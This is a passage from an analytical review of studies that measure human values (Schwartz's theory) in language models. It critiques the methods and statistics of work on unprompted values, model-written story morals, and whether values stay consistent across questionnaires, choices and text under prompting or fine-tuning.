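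Combining values into higher-order groups doesn't cancel out the errors, either. Of the wrong first choices, 55.5% fell in a different group from the correct value. Overall, the models' answers overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

A trained detector's mistakes seem much stranger at first. Yeste and Rosso (2026) report in *Beyond Independent Labels* that 51% of their detector's false alarms were for values opposite to every correct one, and only 19% were for values within two steps of a correct one. If a sentence expressed just one of the 19 values, about 22% of random false alarms would fall in each group. For one sentence about dominance, the detector also reported benevolence–dependability and universalism–concern.

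But about half the test sentences express no value. If a detector reports a value in one of them, there is no correct value for it to be near, and the mistake automatically meets the definition of an opposite error. The paper doesn't explain how the calculation treats these cases. If the calculation includes them, they could account for most of the excess, so the 51% is not good evidence that detectors confuse opposites.

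### Values nobody asked for

A text can also bring in values that its prompt never mentioned. To look for this, Fischer and colleagues counted the words from each value's list across all the replies. When the prompts were portraits, universalism came first with 1,385 words, followed by self-direction with 1,285, and tradition came last with 322. Universalism and self-direction also led when the prompts were definitions or names.

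They had decided in advance that an excess of universalism, benevolence, self-direction and stimulation in such totals would suggest a liberal slant, and an excess of conformity, tradition, security and power a conservative one. They found some evidence of a liberal slant but judged explicit bias to be small, partly because people in general also rate universalism and self-direction highly.

The totals can't support either conclusion, because the values had different numbers of prompts. Universalism had nine portraits and tradition had three, so ChatGPT wrote three times as many texts about universalism as about tradition. About half of the universalism words (689 of 1,385) come from those universalism texts.

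Counting how often a value's words appear in replies about other values is a better measure of what the model adds unasked. The other 696 universalism words are spread over 14 narrower values outside universalism, or about 50 words in the 15 replies for each value. The table gives the same figure for every value.

| Value | Portraits | Words in all replies | Unasked words per 15 replies | Share of unasked words | Share on the web |
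| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 6 | 1,285 | 61 | 19% | 17% |
| Universalism | 9 | 1,385 | 50 | 15% | 11% |
| Achievement | 3 | 819 | 40 | 12% | 15% |
| Benevolence | 6 | 1,095 | 39 | 12% | 11% |
| Power | 6 | 898 | 33 | 10% | 11% |
| Conformity | 6 | 839 | 31 | 10% | 11% |
| Stimulation | 3 | 665 | 28 | 8% | 5% |
| Security | 6 | 730 | 20 | 6% | 8% |
| Hedonism | 3 | 471 | 18 | 5% | 6% |
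| Tradition | 3 | 322 | 7 | 2% | 5% |

Self-direction now leads instead of universalism, and tradition almost disappears. But the word lists are also unequal, so the last column gives each value's share in web text for comparison. Relative to those shares, self-direction is only slightly overrepresented, universalism and stimulation are more clearly so, and tradition has less than half its web share.

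By Fischer and colleagues' criterion, this is a moderate slant. The four values they associate with liberal views make up 54% of the unasked words, compared with 44% on the web. The four they associate with conservative views make up 28%, compared with 35% on the web. But the web is only a rough baseline for short essays, so part of the slant may come from the kind of text.

Universalism words also do not always express liberal views. Most of the unasked ones (426 of 696) appear in replies about security, tradition and conformity. For example, "Rules keep society stable" contains a universalism word but makes a conservative argument. Fischer and colleagues themselves note that ChatGPT may use these words in a more conservative sense.

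The value ChatGPT appears to add most also depends on how the researchers describe the values they ask for. When the prompts were definitions, unasked universalism words rose from 3.3 to 7.8 per reply, while self-direction words fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.7. The definitions mention environments and social standards, which probably explains much of the rise.

### Do human preferences explain the totals?

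Fischer and colleagues suggest that the high totals for universalism and self-direction reflect what people generally value. They tested this with a regression, which estimated how much each value's word count depended on the value's average importance in surveys from nine countries in the early to mid-1990s and on the median frequency of its dictionary words in English. The table shows how many standard deviations the word count rises when either factor rises by one standard deviation.

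| Prompts | Human rating | Word frequency | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portraits | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.605 |
| Definitions | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.189 |
| Names | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.398 |

Each row uses only ten data points, one for each value, so the estimates are very uncertain. Only the effect of human ratings for portraits is distinguishable from zero, and its uncertainty range is 0.06 to 1.19. For names, word frequency predicts the counts better than human ratings do, but its effect could be due to chance.

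The three regressions don't all predict the same quantity. Both factors are centred, so the constant in each published equation should equal the average word count. For portraits it is 850.9, which is the average total per value. For definitions it is 144.5, which is the average count in replies about the matching value, not the average total of 355.6. The constant for names, 137.5, is also too low to be an average total, since the six totals that the paper reports for names add up to 1,955. The regressions for definitions and names therefore can't test a claim about totals.

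For the portraits, the unequal number of prompts per value is a simpler explanation. The number of portraits for each value correlates with its total at 0.82, which accounts for 67% of the variation, more than human ratings and word frequency explain together. Universalism, which people rate highly, also had the most portraits, so an effect of the design could easily appear in the regression as an effect of human preferences.

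Counting only the unasked words removes most of this problem. These counts correlate at 0.87 with how common each list's words are on the web. Ten data points are too few to rule out an additional effect of human preferences, but little variation is left for such an effect to explain.

Texts by people also give reason to doubt that value ratings determine word counts. The students who wrote life stories for Fischer and colleagues rated universalism third among the ten values, but only 5% to 6% of the value words in their stories related to it, compared with 25% to 31% for benevolence. The kind of text seems to matter more than the writer's priorities, since people telling stories about their own lives mention friends and family, while a chatbot explaining an abstract statement mentions society.

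Models may still lean towards universalism, as questionnaires, which don't depend on word lists, suggest. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Research*, gave the PVQ-RR to models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini and found that they generally emphasised universalistic and prosocial values. The models that Rozen and colleagues tested also ranked tolerance and the protection of nature higher than people do. The 2023 word totals add very little to this evidence.

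### Values in the morals of stories

Comparing models with people doing the same task is a better way to find out what models add. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and asked people to write the moral of the story. They collected 588 morals from people, and 392 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt told the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country but mentioned no values.

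Two model judges then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expresses. GPT-4o found none of them in 35.9% of the human morals, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. Gemini found values in nearly all the morals, but it also found none more often in the human morals (4.8%) than in the models' (0.1%).

For example, one person's moral was "Fate always finds you", which fits none of the ten values well, whereas GPT-4o wrote that the search for truth and personal freedom may require courage. The table shows the percentage of morals in which each judge found a value.

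| Value | People, judged by GPT-4o | GPT-4o, judged by GPT-4o | Gemini, judged by GPT-4o | People, judged by Gemini | GPT-4o, judged by Gemini | Gemini, judged by Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
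| Achievement | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Both judges found security, self-direction, benevolence and universalism more often in the models' morals than in the human ones, and hedonism and power less often. Wu and Piper conclude that models favour widely shared values and neglect rarer or more contested ones. They include achievement among the neglected values, but the table doesn't support that. As a judge, Gemini found achievement more often in both models' morals than in the human ones, and GPT-4o found it more often in Gemini's.

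The absolute percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o found security in 17.3% of the human morals and Gemini found it in 65.1%, a much larger difference than any between people and models. GPT-4o also found security almost twice as often in its own morals as in Gemini's, while Gemini found it about equally often in both. A judge may detect a value most easily when the text expresses it as the judge would.

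Wu and Piper had no human labels to settle such differences, and they warn against treating the judges' labels as the truth. Some of the gap may also come from how they chose the human morals. They discarded about 12% because these closely resembled the models' answers and might have come from a chatbot. If people wrote all the discarded morals and each expressed a value, the share of human morals without a value would fall from 35.9% to about 32% by GPT-4o's count, still far above the models' 2.6%.

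Readers didn't object to the extra values. In a separate survey on five of the stories, people from the same language groups preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. But a researcher who prompts a model with benevolence can't attribute all the benevolence in the text to the prompt. When GPT-4o was used to judge its own morals, it identified benevolence in a third of them, though it hadn't been asked to include that value. A fair test therefore has to compare each prompted text with what the same model writes for the same task without a value prompt.

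## Does a value expressed in one format carry over to others?

A model prompted to value security might give every security item on a questionnaire a high rating and still advise a user to leave a steady job for a start-up. Questionnaires are quick to run, but they are a poor way to choose a prompt unless their scores predict what the model writes and recommends.

In the few studies that test it, a prompted value carries over fairly well to other questionnaires and to multiple-choice actions, but there is less evidence about ordinary text. Most studies that compare formats either examine a model's defaults, the values it expresses when none is specified, or train a value into the model.

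### Defaults in short and long answers

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the default values in short and long answers from small open models in the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo families. They tested each model before and after instruction tuning.

For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset lists the values behind each action, from a set of 301. Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. Every value starts at 25, and the values behind the chosen action win as a team. In their example, a model first chooses an action backed by honesty, compassion and three other values over one backed by privacy and independence. The scores hardly change, because TrueSkill already gives five equally scored values a high chance of beating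 two. The model then chooses an action backed by honesty, courage and integrity over one backed by compassion and three other values, which raises honesty to 29.5 and lowers compassion to 20.6.

For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a question, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

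Preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly, however many arguments the long answers contained. Instruction tuning modestly improved the agreement. Preferences also differed among the long answers, with those from ten and 20 arguments matching each other better than either matched those from five.

However, the short and long scores differ in more than length. The short score depends on the dataset's labels and on how many values are behind each action, while the long score depends on GPT-4o's labels and the order of the arguments. These differences could lower the correlation even if the model's preferences were the same in both formats. But they can't explain the disagreement between long answers, because Nair and Wang scored all of those the same way.

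Random variation further lowers the agreement between the short and long tests. If repeats of the short test correlate at 0.8 and repeats of the long test at 0.5, the two tests should correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if they measure exactly the same preferences. This probably affected OLMo in particular, since its preferences varied a good deal between repeated long answers.

### Defaults in statements and actions

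Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether models choose actions that fit the values they endorse. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario, seven models stated how far they agreed with each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory. In a separate task, they chose between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and measured the gap as a distance:

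distance = |stated agreement − agreement shown by the chosen actions|

The gap between a model's stated agreement with a value and its choices is the difference between their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If stated agreement with independence is 0.9 and the choices score 0.4, the gap is 0.5. Most gaps were small for GPT-4o-mini. Being independent, choosing one's own goals and being moderate had some of the widest. Gaps also varied by country. Choosing one's own goals had the widest gap of all in the Philippines but only a small one in the United States.

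The researchers also reduced each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and counted the mismatches among the 7,392 combinations of scenario and value.

| Model | Agreed with the value but chose against it | Disagreed with the value but chose in its favour | Mismatches as a share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
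| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The models look much less consistent on the paper's main measure, an F1 score for disagreement, which averages 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But only 20% to 30% of answers are "disagree", and Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

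The share of matches can overstate consistency. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions matched in 84.5% of cases, but its F1 score and mismatch counts imply that about 71% would have matched by chance, because both its statements and its actions usually favoured the value. Its consistency was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

The models' stated values and chosen actions also mismatched in different ways. In nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches, it chose an action that favoured a value it had rejected, while in most of Claude's, it chose an action that went against a value it had endorsed. A general tendency to choose actions that favour the given value could explain much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap.

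Some mismatches may come from the actions themselves. One action meant to express social power is making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. A model could give answers that oppose dominance over others but support this behavior in a manager.

The answers a model is allowed to give can change the result even more. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, Llama 3.1 405B's value rankings from the two tasks correlated at about 0.2. Allowing "equal" and "depends" in the first task, and leaving those answers out of the ranking, raised the correlation to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because few clear choices remained.

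### Values set by a prompt

*Teaching Values to Machines* tests whether prompted values carry over to opinions and behaviour. Each prompt begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values", names a value such as power, and briefly defines it. Models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values agreed more with conservative political statements than models prompted with self-transcendence or openness to change. Research on people finds the same pattern.

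Seven models also completed a value questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. The researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behaviour across the simulated respondents, then compared these correlations with those from human studies. The model and human patterns correlated at 0.78 on average for a game about sharing money with charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.64 for personality. The match was weaker for the choice of charitable causes (0.45) and for helping and sharing (0.39).

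The prompts therefore have broadly human-like effects beyond the value questionnaire. But the behaviour is only self-reported, in answers to more questionnaires about things like how often the model helps its neighbours. Like the maps of values, the comparison also doesn't account for how strong the correlations are.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the value description with a completed value questionnaire, so the models had to infer the person's values from 40 answers. The average match with human studies fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B's match rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can evidently work out the fitting behaviour from questionnaire answers, but others need a description of the value.

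*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested choices between actions, using 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, which two language models had written to express four different Schwartz values. Four models were right 88.7% of the time on average when told to pick the action that best fits a named value, compared with 25% for guessing. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for the value of achievement.

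Prompted values carried over to most choices, which is more important than the drop. Matching words between the value and the action may have helped, since one action for tradition is to remind a former partner of "the family traditions and values you both agreed to uphold". Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play, but choosing another action isn't necessarily a failure, because even someone who values achievement may sensibly put a child's needs first in a family dispute.

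Prompts that list many values are less reliable. Before presenting the dilemmas, Mahajan and colleagues instructed each model with its own ranking of the 16 values. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices rose for a few models but fell for many, including those in the Claude family. An earlier study they cite found an improvement of about 23% with three values and only 4% with six.

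Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, prompted models with a person's gender, age, politics or education instead of a value. To measure the effect on text, they took real questions, mostly from chatbot users and advice forums, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each of five prepared replies. Earlier research had linked the replies to values by having 681 people fill in a value questionnaire and rate how similar each reply was to their own thinking.

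On a 40-item questionnaire, the prompts shifted seven models' values in roughly the same direction as the real differences between groups of Europeans. The average similarity was 0.60 for the questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

That average combines large positive and negative scores. The similarity was 0.62 for women and −0.59 for men, and 0.65 for left-wing and −0.69 for right-wing people. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so the two prompts seem to have shifted the replies in much the same direction. Perhaps adding any description of a person changes a model's text in a similar way. Naming a value is more direct and may work better, but Song and colleagues didn't test it.

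### Values trained into a model

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, trained Meta's LLaMA-7B to match the value profiles of 128 groups in the European Social Survey. In one training task, the model learned to say that it would make arguments that fit the profile and would not make the others. In the other, it learned to rate how much an argument was like the model itself. They then had the model answer 123 other survey questions, on topics such as politics, trust and well-being, and compared its answers with the real group's.

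The table shows the average squared error after rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Value questionnaire | Everyday behaviour | Survey opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA with the profile in the prompt | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT with the profile in the prompt | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| LLaMA trained on arguments | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA trained on ratings | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
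| LLaMA trained on both | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

Compared with prompting the same model, training on both tasks removed most of the questionnaire error but only about a quarter of the opinion error. It made almost no difference on everyday behaviour, where the target was the profile's own score rather than what real people did. Training on arguments alone gave worse opinion predictions than prompting, so learning to argue in line with a profile didn't carry over to survey answers.

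Even the best opinion predictions had a squared error of 0.099, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.31, or three points on a scale from 0 to 10. If a group's average answers lie between 0.2 and 0.8, always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.09. Kang and colleagues didn't include this comparison, so their results don't show that the model had learned much about the groups' opinions.

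Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of transfer in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They used ratings of 594 value descriptions to train three models, with a separate version of each model for each value. To train the security version, for example, they gave every security description the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and kept the model's original ratings for the others. On new descriptions, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

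They then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who recently got out of debt has refused a friend a large loan. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to blame the writer. Nie and colleagues scored the change in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts:

gain = change in the expected verdict − change in the opposite verdict + 0.5 × change in the remaining verdict

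If training moves ten percentage points from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong", the gain is 10 − (−10), or 20%. The table shows the average gains for the seven values with enough posts, and for conformity after the researchers reworded its descriptions.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
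| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Conformity, reworded | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

The training data contained only ratings, so the models must already have had some connection between a value and the verdicts it favours. This is evidence that their understanding of a value carries across formats. GPT-4o decided which verdict each value favours, but two people who checked its decisions on 290 posts found them generally reasonable, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average.

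Conformity carried over to other formats only after its descriptions were reworded. The original descriptions were mostly about restraint and following rules, while the new ones described active behaviour. Rewriting the descriptions of three other values in the opposite direction, from active behaviour to restraint, weakened their transfer in all three models. Wording also partly explained why models prompted to reject conformity struggled to do so.

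Values transferred less consistently to the MACHIAVELLI games. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, as expected in games that reward reaching goals. Lowering power left the games' measure of power-seeking unchanged in one model, raised it in another and reduced it slightly in the third. Nie and colleagues point out that their descriptions concern legitimate influence and recognition, which differ from what the games count as power.

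Neither training study settles whether a prompted value carries over to other formats. Training changes the model and can build new connections, while a prompt can only use connections the model already has. A prompt also works partly by making the model more compliant, an effect that *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found even in jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). A value might therefore carry over after training but not from a prompt, or the reverse.

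### Do people carry their values over?

These inconsistencies may mean that models have no unified understanding of a value, only separate habits for answering questionnaires, writing essays and making choices. Or the formats may measure different things, in which case people should be inconsistent across them too.

To test whether values carry over between formats, Huang and colleagues gave 47 Americans a value questionnaire and about 110 of the study's Reddit questions. The average questionnaire profile correlated with average choices on the Reddit questions at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for ten models without a value prompt. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference is far too small to show that models are less consistent.

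People's and models' average choices also correlated with each other at 0.99, so both groups' choices differed from their questionnaire answers in nearly the same way. This is most likely because the actions written for some values were better advice. This supports the second reading, at least for multiple-choice actions.

Song and colleagues found a clearer difference between models and people. For eight models given no persona, value rankings from two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74, but questionnaire rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with rankings based on the probabilities the models gave to replies. People's questionnaire profiles, however, helped predict which replies they considered similar to their own thinking.

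The comparison isn't entirely fair, because rating a reply is much more like filling in a questionnaire than writing a reply is. The probability a model assigns to a reply also depends on the reply's length, topic and style. Correcting for length didn't close the gap, but topic and style could still hide a model's preferences.

Questionnaire items also make the value easy to recognise. When Song and colleagues asked models which value or personality trait an item measures, the models' average F1 score was about 0.7 for the value questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. Rewriting the value items to be less obvious seemed to make the models' answers somewhat less consistent, although this could be due to chance (*p* = .078). The effect was larger and clearer for personality items.

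Models therefore seem to apply a value more consistently when the wording makes it obvious. This is a limitation for their default behavior, because users' questions seldom name the value at stake. It is less serious for value prompts, which do name the value. The models in Huang and colleagues' study could usually match a named value to an action in an unfamiliar situation, which would be difficult if they understood the value only in questionnaires.
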